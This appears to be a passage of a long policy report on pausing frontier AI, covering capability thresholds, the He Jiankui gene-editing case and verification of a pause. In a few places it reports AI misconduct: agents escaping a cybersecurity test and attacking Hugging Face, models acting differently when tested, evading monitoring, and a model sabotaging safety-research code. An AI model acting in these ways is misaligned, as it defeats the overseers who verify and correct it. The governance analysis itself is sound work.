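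Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a loss limit as part of a larger set of rules. They think current models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could find ways around the limit. They also fear that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, so capabilities could jump if the limit ended or someone stole the methods. They propose limiting research on pretraining algorithms as well, which again requires someone to decide which research counts.

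Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded outside evaluators would check the results, and companies would also observe the waiting period Amodei proposed. These measures cover more of what people fear about new models, but each depends on tests that experts can dispute.

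### Limits on what a model can do

AI Futures Project defines pacing as controlling when developers build AIs "above a specified capability level", so a capability limit fits its aim directly. However, nobody can test a model before it exists. Developers can test partly trained versions and stop when one gets close to the limit, but later training may add abilities quickly. Testing can also be dangerous, as it was when OpenAI's agents broke out during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face.

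Two competent teams can test the same model and reach different verdicts. Suppose a rule covers any model that completes a certain hacking task at least half the time. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts is below the limit. But if testers allow three independent attempts and count any success, its success rate rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, which is over the limit. Giving the model better tools or more time to reason can also raise its score above the limit. A failed test shows only that the testers did not get the model to succeed, and a company that wants its model to stay below the limit has little reason to try hard to get a success.

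Models may also recognise a test and behave differently, a problem that Pachocki expects to grow. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that people may also disagree about whether a long task has been done well. Managers have this problem with employees whose projects last months. Yet the ability to carry out long research projects is among those that supporters of a pause most want to detect.

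Tests go out of date too. PauseAI's definition also covers any model that its developers expect to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. That was roughly GPT-4's score in 2023, and many cheap models have since passed it. A scale that combines several tests, such as the Epoch index, stays useful longer because its maintainers can add harder ones. But someone still has to decide whether danger begins at a score of 140 or 160.

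A rule could go further and refer to harm directly. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would let the government block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). These figures are more precise than the virus policy's "significant negative societal consequences", but officials would still have to predict the harm.

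### The objection to safety cases

Many capability-based proposals would let a company continue past a threshold if it could show that its safeguards were good enough. It would do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe for a particular use. This is attractive because a company with better safeguards could go faster, so companies would have a reason to improve theirs.

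AI Futures Project thinks safety cases are currently the wrong basis for pacing. Lifland argues that the current state of risk assessment makes contested judgement calls about blocking models unavoidable. The company would write the safety case and hold most of the evidence, and reviewers would have no agreed method for deciding whether a very capable model might deceive them. Larsen and colleagues consider a loss limit harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it at least involves a concrete number.

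The objection is strongest when a pause begins only after reviewers reject a safety case, because a company could keep working while the two sides argued. If the company had to convince reviewers before it continued, disagreement would keep the model on hold. Much of the restraint would then come from the burden of proof, as it did for growers who applied to use methyl bromide. Despite the problems, Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh public risks against their own benefits. He prefers caps on the compute that companies use for capabilities research, though these also depend on judgement about how to classify projects.

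### A list or a forecast

The 2014 virus pause combined a list of viruses, which was easy to check, with a forecast of each experiment's result, which tracked the danger more closely but was open to dispute. A compute limit resembles the list but goes out of date faster. A virus can stay on a list for decades, while a compute limit may permit ten times as much in about two years. Capability limits resemble the forecast. A loss limit falls between the two because it measures the model itself but is a poor guide to what the model will do after further training.

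Governments could use each measure at the stage where it works best. A company planning a run above a low compute threshold would have to notify an inspector. During pretraining, it would have to stop at the loss limit, and it could not use or sell the finished model until outside evaluators had tested it. To get around the rule, a company would have to evade every limit if crossing any one of them stopped the work, but just the easiest one if the rule applied only to models that crossed them all.

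### Who may change the definition

Any numerical limit will need changing, so someone must have the authority to change it. California's technology department must review the definitions in SB 53 every year and recommend updates, but only the legislature can change them. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold itself, subject to objections from the European Parliament and member governments. Scher and colleagues would require only a small number of governments to agree to a change, so that the coalition could respond quickly. Pachocki's proposal does not name anyone to judge whether companies have reached the milestone that would let them pass a limit. If each company judged for itself, it could lift its own limit whenever it no longer wanted to wait.

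People who understand compute thresholds tend to have a stake in where they are set. Anthropic supported 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point for SB 53 but has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish said that the higher threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that 10²⁵ is about one-hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models and could burden small developers and benefit rich ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). McCandlish thinks the change would affect Anthropic more than most rivals because Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. Neither argument establishes the right threshold, but both are good reasons not to let developers make the final decision.

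A limit that falls automatically would make it safer for the authority to do nothing. Suppose a ban starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and the limit drops threefold each year unless the authority votes otherwise. After three years, the limit would be about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. If training methods improved threefold a year, it would still permit about the same level of ability as at the start. If they improved fivefold a year, it would permit a level of ability that would have required about 4.6 times the original limit at the start, or (5/3)³, compared with 125 times under a fixed limit. An independent laboratory could correct the rate each year by measuring how much compute it takes to match an old reference model. That laboratory would need unusually tight security, because its work would reveal the most efficient methods.

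The authority could also make limits harder to loosen than to tighten. A technical body might lower a limit immediately, while raising it would require published evidence of lower risk, a public comment period and a vote by people with no stake in the companies. Each increase could expire after a year, so its supporters would have to justify it again. The revision of the recombinant DNA guidelines had several of these features.

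But a limit that nobody can raise amounts to a permanent ban, and members who expected it to be temporary may leave, as Japan left the whaling commission. A pause on AI should therefore state in advance what evidence would justify a higher limit. Pachocki's milestone is a start, but "a successor" to current monitoring should have to pass a test, such as catching a set share of the deceptive behaviour that outside evaluators have trained into a model.

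## The He Jiankui case and the rules on heritable gene editing

Stating in advance what evidence would end a pause gives people a reason to respect it, but it also lets impatient people claim they have met the conditions. In 2017 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui made such a claim about heritable gene editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that the change can pass to later generations. His experiment produced three children. It plainly broke Chinese rules, and no exemption covered it. But he could use the wording of international statements to justify the work, and that wording may have made some of the people he told slower to act.

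### What the rules forbade before November 2018

In 2012 researchers turned CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, into a cheap and fairly precise tool for editing genes. Three years later a Chinese team used it on human embryos that could never have become babies. The American, British and Chinese science academies then held a summit in Washington. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the summit's organising committee concluded that laboratory research on embryos should go ahead but that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited one. The committee called clinical use "irresponsible" until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" for the proposed use.

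The Gladstone Institutes, an American research organisation, later described this in *Scientists Comment on Claim of Gene-Edited Babies* as an agreement to pause. The agreement was weak because the committee's twelve members had no power over anyone else and did not say who would decide when the conditions had been met.

In February 2017, *Human Genome Editing*, a committee report from the US National Academies, took a more permissive line. It concluded that trials "might be permitted" after much more research, for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. It set ten conditions, but conceded that terms such as "reasonable alternatives" and "serious disease" were "necessarily vague" because societies would interpret them differently. It predicted that some opponents would find the conditions strict enough to prevent every trial.

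Others thought the conditions would prevent very little. The first was "absence of reasonable alternatives", but nearly all couples who carry a genetic disease can already have a healthy child by screening embryos and implanting an unaffected one. In *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report*, Lowthorp and Darnovsky (2017) write that Lowthorp asked at the launch of the Academies' report whether a couple with moral objections to screening would meet this condition, and committee member Robin Lovell-Badge said they would. Lowthorp and Darnovsky also complained that the report had abandoned the 2015 demand for broad societal consensus. They belong to a group that opposes all heritable editing, but they described the report accurately on both points.

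Chinese rules were much clearer about pregnancies from edited embryos. The Library of Congress' *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018) explains that a Chinese laboratory could edit human embryos and study them for up to 14 days but could not implant them.

| Rule | What it ruled out | Whom it bound | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 summit statement | Any clinical use, until safety and consensus | Nobody by law | None |
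| 2017 US academies' report | Trials that fail any of ten conditions | Nobody by law | None |
| China's 2003 guidelines on embryo research | Implanting an edited research embryo | Researchers in China | None stated |
| China's 2001 rules for fertility clinics, with their technical standards | Altering an embryo's genes for reproduction, and treatment by unapproved institutions | Clinics and their staff | A fine of up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,300) for the clinic, and administrative punishment for staff |

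The clinic rules also mentioned criminal prosecution, but the criminal law had no offence that covered making gene-edited babies.

China had tightened its clinic standards after an earlier case. In 2003 a team reported a pregnancy in China from an embryo made by transferring a nucleus between eggs. The team included the fertility doctor John Zhang, who was discussing a joint clinic with He Jiankui fifteen years later. According to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, the health ministry quickly responded to the pregnancy with guidelines that prohibited both the technique and gene editing to treat infertility.

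### How He turned conditions into permission

On 7 March 2017, three weeks after the American report came out, He applied to a Shenzhen hospital for ethical approval. He told the reviewers that the US academies had "for the first time" approved editing embryos to treat serious disease, according to MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?*. The academies advise governments and cannot approve experiments in China or elsewhere. Their report had cautioned that heritable editing was not ready for trials in people.

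He Jiankui planned to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells, in embryos whose fathers had HIV. The project was far from meeting the ten conditions, as a comparison with some of them shows.

| Condition in the 2017 report | He's project |
|---|---|
| No reasonable alternative | His team washed the fathers' sperm, which already kept the virus from the embryos |
| Only to prevent a serious disease | HIV infection is serious, but the embryos did not have it |
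| Only genes shown to cause the disease or strongly predispose people to it | The usual form of CCR5 is normal and healthy |
| Only changes to versions that are common and known to be harmless | The twins received new versions that nobody had studied |
| As much transparency as patients' privacy allows | He entered the trial in a public register only in November 2018 |

Only the condition about serious disease leaves much room for argument. Yet when Alta Charo, a bioethicist who had helped write the report, asked He about its principles in November 2018, he replied, "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria." *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019), the fullest account of the affair, records the exchange.

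The report gave He Jiankui an authority to cite, but not the idea itself, since he had begun assembling his team in June 2016, eight months before it appeared. Anyone who read only its main conclusion would have learned that the most respected scientific body in the field no longer ruled out heritable gene editing.

### From the first couples to the prison sentence

He had earned his doctorate under Michael Deem at Rice University and then worked for Stephen Quake at Stanford. In 2012 he joined the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, with a reported $6 million in start-up money from a city programme, and founded a company that made gene-sequencing machines. Provincial investigators later said he had raised the money for the embryo experiment himself.

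At a small meeting in California in January 2017, He presented work on mice, monkeys and discarded human embryos. He wrote that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later he applied to the hospital, promising children who could resist HIV, smallpox and cholera. The application carried the signatures of seven members of the ethics committee, whose chair had once been a director of He's company. The hospital said afterwards that it suspected forgery and that the committee had never met to discuss the project.

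He recruited eight couples through a Beijing support group for people with HIV. The first two came to his university on 10 June 2017 to review the consent forms, which described the project as AIDS vaccine research. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) adds that the forms did not explain how unintended changes to the DNA might affect a child. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so the team sent other people to take the blood tests in their place. The rules also left the couples little hope of getting ordinary, safe treatment legally in China, which made He's offer harder to refuse.

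The first transfer of an edited embryo failed. By April 2018 one woman was pregnant with twins. She gave birth that autumn, in October according to Cohen and in November according to Marchione of the Associated Press. He Jiankui hoped to announce the births alongside a published paper, but on 8 November he had listed the trial on China's public clinical trial register, where Antonio Regalado of MIT Technology Review found it. Regalado's story appeared on 26 November, the day before a second international summit opened in Hong Kong, and within hours the Associated Press broke the news of the births.

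The website of *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an article hailing "a historical breakthrough" and deleted it once the condemnation began. Two days later He presented his data at the summit and revealed that another woman was pregnant. On 29 November the government ordered his team to stop.

A Shenzhen court convicted He and two colleagues of illegal medical practice on 30 December 2019. *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that all three pleaded guilty, that the team had fabricated its certificate of ethical review, and that a third baby had been born. The court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Zhang Renli received two years, and Qin Jinzhou received a suspended sentence of 18 months. Most of these details come from Xinhua because the court did not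 publish its reasoning, which the bioethicists Lei and Qiu complained about in *Chinese Bioethicists* (2020).

The science was poor as well. Some people are born without a stretch of 32 DNA letters in the CCR5 gene, and this deletion protects them against most strains of HIV. He's edits damaged the gene in other places, so neither twin has the natural deletion, and one of them kept a working copy of the gene and gained no protection. Chen and colleagues report unintended changes elsewhere in the girls' DNA. According to *For rules on creating CRISPR babies from edited embryos, scientists call a do-over* (2019), even a perfect edit could have done harm, because researchers have linked the loss of CCR5 to greater vulnerability to flu and West Nile virus. In *Gene-edited babies*, the biologists Wang and Yang (2019) concluded that He lacked the necessary understanding of genetics and gene editing.

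### The people who knew

Ryan Ferrell, whom He hired to handle publicity, counted about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what He was doing before it became public. Their reactions varied a great deal:

- Quake discouraged the idea, then urged He to obtain proper ethical approval. On hearing of the pregnancy he wrote, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!"
- Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He's company, warned that He was risking the child's health, and asked not to "be kept in the loop".
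- Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor who had helped write the 2017 report, spent at least half an hour early in 2018 telling He angrily why the project was wrong.
- William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, spent many hours trying to slow He down.
- Pei Duanqing, a Chinese stem cell scientist and another of the 2017 report's authors, strongly criticised the experiment when He told him a few months before the Hong Kong summit, according to two unnamed sources.
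- Deem, He's former supervisor, took part and defended the work.

None of them made it public. Porteus assumed that He would drop the plan, and told AP that "in retrospect, I could have raised a hue and cry" (*Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?*, 2018). Porteus met He after the failed transfer and at least some weeks before news of the twins' pregnancy, so a prompt report to the Chinese authorities might have prevented all three births. By April, when Quake and Mello heard of the pregnancy, a report could probably have prevented only the third birth.

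Kofler (2019) notes in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* that several who stayed silent said they had been unsure what He intended. Chen and colleagues add that scientists treat private discussions of unpublished work as confidential and may shun anyone who breaks that confidence. Most of the 60 were based outside China and may not have known its rules or which office to write to. Some had business ties to He, and Deem held a small stake in two of his companies. Employees who see something alarming inside an AI company have similar reasons to keep quiet.

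A worried scientist could have written to He's university, China's health ministry or a journalist, and Regalado's story did lead to the end of the experiment within days. But no organisation had the job of receiving such a report, checking it and protecting the sender. Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020) proposed creating one in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*. Such a mechanism would have helped someone like Porteus, who was sure the project was wrong, more than someone who preferred not to know.

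George Church, a Harvard geneticist, thought the Chinese government must have known all along, given its surveillance and He's lack of secrecy. Nobody has produced evidence for this, although a text message shows that He discussed the timing of his announcement with a "Mayor Xie", whom two of He's associates identified as a deputy mayor of a Shenzhen district.

### An unclear rule, a missing detector and a weak penalty

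Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William Hurlbut's son, blames the unclear rule, arguing that scientific leaders failed to draw a bright enough line and so "contributed to this". Charo answered by asking whether anyone could believe that a call for a moratorium from her committee would have stopped He. Charo is probably right about He himself. China forbade the implantation outright, and He would not have needed to forge a certificate or send substitutes to a blood test if he had sincerely thought he had permission.

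The conditional wording may have mattered more for the people around him. Under an unconditional ban, advice to get approval would have made no sense, because nobody could have approved the trial. Once leading scientists had said that trials might be permitted, a colleague who heard that a hospital committee had approved the plan could suppose that oversight was working. But clearer wording would not have been enough. Porteus knew the ten conditions well and had no doubt that the project failed them, yet he did not report it either.

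The lack of any way to detect violations was the most serious of the three faults. In China, each institution's own committee handled ethical review. In *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, Zou, Li and Tao (2025) describe committees that had no clear outside supervision, and whose members often held several other posts and had no training for the task. Nobody seems to have asked the hospital whether its committee had met. About 20 months passed between the application and Regalado's story, and Regalado found the trial only because He Jiankui had registered it to get credit for it.

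The 2001 rules set very small penalties. The court fined He a hundred times the maximum for a clinic under those rules, but to do so prosecutors had to use an offence meant for people who practise medicine without a licence. A licensed fertility doctor who had done the same thing might have escaped that charge. Liu (2020), in *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, points out that similar conduct could have brought up to 10 years in prison in Britain and 20 in France. The threat of a longer sentence probably would not have deterred He, who seems to have expected praise. It might have deterred the colleagues and clinic staff he depended on, who stood to gain much less.

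### Calls for a moratorium and the objections

In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing* (2018), the organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned He's experiment as irresponsible and said that the risks were still too great for any trial. They also said it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards such trials. Critics were appalled when the heads of the academies then published an editorial calling for agreed international standards. In Michigan Public (2018), Benjamin Hurlbut asked why, because one man had crossed a line, it was urgent to agree "on how that line should be crossed next time". The organisers could reply that standards would make it easier to tell a reckless trial from a careful one. But because the statement came days after the scandal, it made He's experiment seem premature rather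 than wrong.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical uses of heritable gene editing. They included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two pioneers of CRISPR, and Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 call to pause recombinant DNA work. Governments would voluntarily commit to allowing no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, allowed perhaps two years for international discussion, justified the decision openly and established that its society broadly agreed. Laboratory research on embryos could continue. Unlike the 2015 statement, the proposal had a fixed term and a procedure for ending the moratorium, but each government would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions.

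Charo's doubt that a moratorium would stop a determined person applies to this plan too. A temporary moratorium also needs a standard for when to end it. Victor Dzau, president of the US National Academy of Medicine, argued that "we have to determine when it is safe enough" well before the objections to embryo editing fade, according to *For rules on creating CRISPR babies from edited embryos, scientists call a do-over*. Committees can write such a standard while a moratorium is in force, so the need for one does not count against a moratorium.

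In 2020 the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing*, the report of an international commission that the academies had set up, advised against any pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could make precise changes reliably and without unwanted ones. It also recommended an international body to receive reports of improper experiments. In 2021 a World Health Organization (WHO) committee proposed a global framework that included a register of gene-editing trials and a confidential way to report illegal or unsafe work. Both proposals are meant to address the lack of a way to detect violations. However, the WHO can only advise governments, and a register reveals little about researchers who hide their work.

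The most recent large appeal came in May 2025, when three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their members treat patients by editing cells that do not pass the changes on to children, and another scandal over embryo editing could damage their field. They therefore have a commercial reason to distance themselves from it. This interest does not make them wrong about safety, and it may make their appeal more durable than one based on conscience alone.

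### New laws in China and a budget clause in America

China moved faster than the international bodies. Since 1 March 2021, implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal has been a crime there, punishable by up to seven years in prison, according to China Daily. The law defines the offence by the act, with no exemption for research or medicine. Unlike the charge against He, it also applies to licensed doctors. But the circumstances must be "serious", and the maximum sentence is three years unless they are especially serious, so a court could still pass a sentence like He's.

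China also created a national ethics committee for science and now requires stricter ethical review. Zou and colleagues still see several agencies with overlapping duties and none clearly in charge, which is a poor way to detect the next case. In July 2024 the national committee's medical branch issued guidelines that call any clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible and not allowed", but add that it could be considered once researchers have resolved the safety issues and there is broad social consensus. This returns to the conditional wording of 2015, although the restriction is now backed by a criminal offence.

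The United States has no law that makes heritable editing a crime. Since December 2015, however, Congress has included a clause in the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) budget that bars the agency from spending money to review any proposal to modify an embryo in a heritable way. No trial can lawfully begin because trials need the FDA's permission and it may not consider the applications. The effect resembles the 1980 halt to federal research on in vitro fertilisation, except that lawmakers intended this one. The clause expires with each budget, so Congress must keep renewing it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, and the full committee restored it within weeks.

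The clause is simple and hard to evade inside the regulated system, because it sets no conditions that an applicant could claim to have met. It also prevents the FDA from building the expertise to judge an application, so if Congress let the clause lapse, the agency would have to start almost from nothing.

### Companies that edit embryos

Private firms are now doing the laboratory work that the pause always allowed. Origin Genomics, a New York start-up led by Cathy Tie, is testing ways to repair disease-causing genes and wants to show that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies*). Another American company, Preventive, announced in 2025 that it had raised nearly $30 million for research on heritable editing, and said it would not attempt a pregnancy unless the research showed the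 method was safe.

This research is legal in much of the United States if no federal money pays for it. It does not weaken the rule, because every version since 2015 has allowed research on embryos outside the body. Some of it may produce the safety evidence needed to decide whether to allow pregnancies with edited embryos. But companies with investors to repay have a strong interest in starting those pregnancies, and they will hold most of the data on whether doing so is safe. They could also take a finished method to a country with weaker rules. In 2017, He Jiankui asked a consultant to find investors for a "genetic medical tourism" business in China or Thailand.

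### Whether the norm failed

Those who think the norm failed can point to the three children born from He's experiment, the roughly 60 people he confided in who kept silent, and the softer language that followed. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". In May 2024 South Africa's health department published guidelines that Zou and colleagues consider more encouraging of heritable editing than those of other countries. On this view, He's experiment shifted the debate from whether to edit future children to when to do it.

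The argument for the opposite view is based on what happened after the disclosure. More than 100 Chinese scientists denounced the work within a day or so, He's university dismissed him, and the government imprisoned him and rewrote the criminal law. China Daily (2020) reported that he was also banned for life from research in the field. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov proposed editing embryos so that deaf couples could have hearing children. He said he would seek official approval but did not get it, and he had not gone ahead when Zou and colleagues wrote in 2025. No country has approved a trial, and a 2020 survey of 96 countries found that 70 had policies against heritable editing and none allowed it.

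No further births from edited embryos are publicly known, but some could have been kept secret. The world learned of the twins because He Jiankui wanted to be famous for them. A clinic that edited an embryo for a paying couple would have good reason to hide it, and the child would look like any other. He's punishment has probably deterred scientists who want recognition, since they now know that publicizing such work would lead to prison. It does much less to deter people who only want money. His own career suggests that even scientists who want recognition are not fully deterred. After his release in 2022 he opened a new laboratory in Beijing, and a year later he publicly proposed editing embryos to protect against Alzheimer's disease, though without starting a pregnancy.

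At least in China, the rule is therefore clearer and the penalty stronger than in 2018. Detection has improved least. Most scientists have also moved from trying to prevent any gene-edited children to trying to prevent unsafe editing. They made that change in published reports and guidelines, so it was closer to revision than to erosion. But the 2015 committee had asked for broad societal consensus as well as safety, and scientists cannot establish that consensus on their own.

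## Verifying an AI pause and responding to breaches

He Jiankui wanted credit for his experiment, but a company or government that broke an AI pause would want to hide the breach, so others would have to look for it. They would have three separate tasks: checking what happens inside declared data centres, checking what research known companies do, and finding undeclared projects.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 mechanisms that could help. Twelve are for known research organisations, eight for secret projects, five for monitored chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Koopmanschap and Barten concentrate on chips, asking how to keep monitored chips from forbidden uses, steer newly made chips into monitored sites, and find hidden chips. If every new chip went to a monitored site, governments would only have to search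 for chips made before the agreement.

### Checking declared data centres

Large data centres are the easiest part of AI development to inspect. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure computing power and that only a few companies have large amounts of it. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each country would register its larger clusters of AI chips within 120 days, listing their locations and serial numbers, and update the register every 90 days. Inspectors would have continuous access to the sites.

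To find out what the chips are doing, inspectors could start with the operator's declaration of every job, then rerun a random sample of the declared work and compare the results. If the work is divided into equal segments and the operator has lied about 1% of them, rerunning 300 random segments gives a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of hitting at least one false one. Inspectors could therefore catch most lies of this size by repeating a tiny part of the centre's work. Rerunning declared jobs cannot reveal a job that the operator left out, so inspectors would also use meters on the power supply, cooling and network to check whether the chips had done more work than declared.

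Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. With 2025 methods, training required chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model did. Slow cables would therefore let a data centre serve customers but make it very hard to train a large model there. They would not stop a capable model running there from doing AI research, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder to verify.

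Data centre owners will worry that inspectors might steal their secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes tapping the network cables and analysing the traffic in a closed environment that releases only a report in an agreed format. Neither side would have to trust the other's digital equipment, because both would rely on repeating calculations, cross-checking the results and physically watching the hardware.

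These tools are not ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims any expertise, judges in a post of 1 December, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Inspectors and satellites would then confirm that they stayed off. Under the draft treaty, operators would likewise have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify. A 2024 estimate, which Scher and colleagues still think reasonable, was that it would take two to five years to develop chips with built-in controls that could resist a cheating government.

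Governments could therefore enforce a pause in declared centres now, but only by giving up much of what the centres are used for. Better tools would mainly make a pause less disruptive, because customers could keep using existing models.

### Checking a known company's research

A meter cannot show whether an experiment tests a forbidden training method. For known companies, Scher thinks the best methods are automated, such as having an AI system read the company's code, experiment logs and research documents. The system would report only possible violations, so inspectors would not see unrelated trade secrets. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the review covered all the code and that nobody could trick the reviewing model. They would also have to check that the model was not sabotaging the review, the way Anthropic's cheating model tried to sabotage code for safety research.

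Human auditors could work full-time inside AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor who sits near the researchers can ask why a computing job is running and notice when the answer makes no sense, which is hard to do from a written report.

Companies could also register their research plans in advance. Scher expects this mostly to prevent accidental violations, but it would also make deliberate ones harder to excuse, since the violator would have had to bypass registration. Under another mechanism, five or more employees from different divisions would regularly sign a statement that the company is doing no forbidden research. This takes little effort and would not stop a skilled deceiver, but each employee would have a personal reason to ask questions before signing.

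Outsiders could also look for unexplained improvement. If a treaty froze both large training runs and research on better methods, models should stop getting much better. A sudden jump in test scores would be a reason to investigate, but not proof of a violation, because test scores are unreliable. This check could also miss a secret project, which would not submit its models for testing.

Some of the stronger measures would be hard on researchers, who might have to use monitored computers and work in secure rooms without their phones. This might affect only thousands or tens of thousands of people, since few have the skills to advance frontier AI. But Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and a treaty that lasted decades would give them a long time to do it.

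### Finding secret projects

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. The estimates below come from Koopmanschap and Barten, except for the last row, which extends their figures to a single server. Chip counts are in units of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| H100-class chips | Power | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | A cooling plant too big for the building, which satellites can usually spot |
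| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Nothing distinctive, since everything fits in a 12-metre container |
| 8 | About 8 kilowatts | Nothing, since the chips fit in one server |

The finding that satellites can spot sites of 10,000 chips rests on one public study with few small sites in its sample, and it assumes that nobody is trying to hide them. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Sales records help narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

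To find smaller projects, investigators would have to rely on people. Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective ways to find secret projects. The US financial regulator already gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would also offer informants and their families asylum and cancel any contract that forbade them to speak.

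Whistleblowing works best when a project employs many people, because any of them might object. If AI systems take over most research, a secret project may need chips but hardly any staff. But inspectors could monitor AI systems far more closely than anyone would accept for human researchers.

When someone reports a suspicious site, the treaty's members could demand a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries gather their own intelligence, and a refusal would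 look suspicious. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, which gives the inspected country no right to refuse, although no member has ever requested a challenge inspection under it.

### What researchers can do with eight chips

The hardest problem for verification is that developers can make some algorithmic advances with very little compute. In a 2025 study, Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft treaty, estimated how much compute had gone into developing the algorithmic advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Scher reports that developers had made about half of these advances with fewer than eight H100-class chips, or roughly 10²¹ operations in total. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

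The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 such chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is more than hobbyists spend, but a small company could easily afford it. Anyone could therefore legally own twice the hardware that half of these advances required. The research would be illegal, but enforcing the chip rules would not uncover it.

Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip limit with training in mind. Under fairly optimistic assumptions, a cluster of that size would need two years to reach the treaty's upper limit for a training run, but only about 18 hours to do 10²¹ operations. The chip limit would therefore hinder the training of large models reasonably well but barely hinder tests of new ideas. The draft allows for lowering it to eight chips, but that would make little difference, since many of the advances took fewer than eight.

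However, an idea developed on a few chips may not work in a frontier model. AI engineers report that many methods succeed in small experiments and then fail in large ones. Scher also cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the benefit of several of the most important advances depends on the scale of training. A secret team with eight chips might produce a long list of promising methods without knowing which would help a frontier model. Advances also differ in size, so half of all advances may not amount to half of all progress. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for training about sevenfold, as much as two years of average progress.

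The team would eventually need a large cluster to turn its ideas into a powerful model, and inspectors would be watching nearly all such clusters. The draft treaty requires anyone training a mid-sized model to submit the code and use only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. This check works even if nobody finds the eight chips, but it fails if the team also has a large secret data centre or saves its discoveries until the pause ends.

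A legal ban would also reduce the number of people doing frontier research. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If so, hidden research on small clusters would probably not ruin a pause of a year or two. Over decades, it could lower the compute needed for a dangerous model until inspectors could no longer watch every cluster capable of training one. AI systems capable of doing research would speed this up, because they could be copied onto any suitable hidden chips.

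### Auditing a company's compute reports

Proposals to slow AI without stopping it need another kind of check, because companies would still use their data centres for both permitted and restricted work. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every such proposal depends on audited reports of how companies use their compute. Even a waiting period for new models, which is not a rule about compute, would achieve little if a company could use the new model on chips that nobody checked.

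Under Larsen and Dean's scheme, a company would first log every job, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person responsible. For research jobs, it would also record the code and data used, and any other jobs or AI agents the job started. An auditor could then trace a job launched by an agent back to whoever started the agent. For jobs that run a model, the company would record whether the output was later used in training.

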